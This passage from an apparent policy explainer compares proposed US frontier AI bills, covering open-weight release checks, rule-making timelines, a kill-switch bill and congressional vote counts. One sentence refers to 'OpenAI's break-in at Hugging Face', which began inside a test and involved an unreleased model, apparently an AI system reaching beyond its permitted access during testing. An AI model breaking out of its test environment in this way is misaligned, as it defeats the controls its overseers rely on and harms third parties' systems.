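
For open models, the July version at least requires developers to reassess the risk before they release the weights. Officials would need to receive that assessment early enough to act before the release. MONITOR's approval rule would avoid this problem for American developers if it covers open models, but it would be much harder to enforce against a company like Moonshot AI, which could publish its weights from China regardless of American law.

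### How long before the rules apply?

Hashim and colleagues call time the biggest problem with SAFE AI. Suppose, optimistically, that each proposal became law on March 1, 2027:

- The emergency powers in SAFE AI would apply almost immediately, but most of its other rules would wait until September 1, 2028.
- Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would have until August 28, 2027 to write its rules. Large developers would need frameworks and auditors by March 1, 2028.
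- Under an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Energy Department would have to start testing by May 30, 2027.

In the 18 months before most of SAFE AI applied, a developer that releases a model every two or three months would release six to nine models. Part of such a wait is hard to avoid. Within the same 180 days, FRONTIER's regulator would have to hire staff, write rules on safety frameworks, verification licences and model updates, and allow time for public comment. It could license the first verification organisations only after that.

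The Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows that Congress could ask for an earlier start. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says it would require government tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the first tests due within 90 days. That might be too soon for a department to test well, but developers could start telling the government about new models and sharing their own test results long before the government was ready for a full review.

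Emergency powers can also fail to cover incidents that happen before a model's release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. However, it covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might not have applied to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which became public two days before the bill was introduced, because the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

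None of these proposals looks close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on FRONTIER and perhaps a December vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one.

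Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would normally need votes from four Republican senators to get a bill to a final vote. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor so far.
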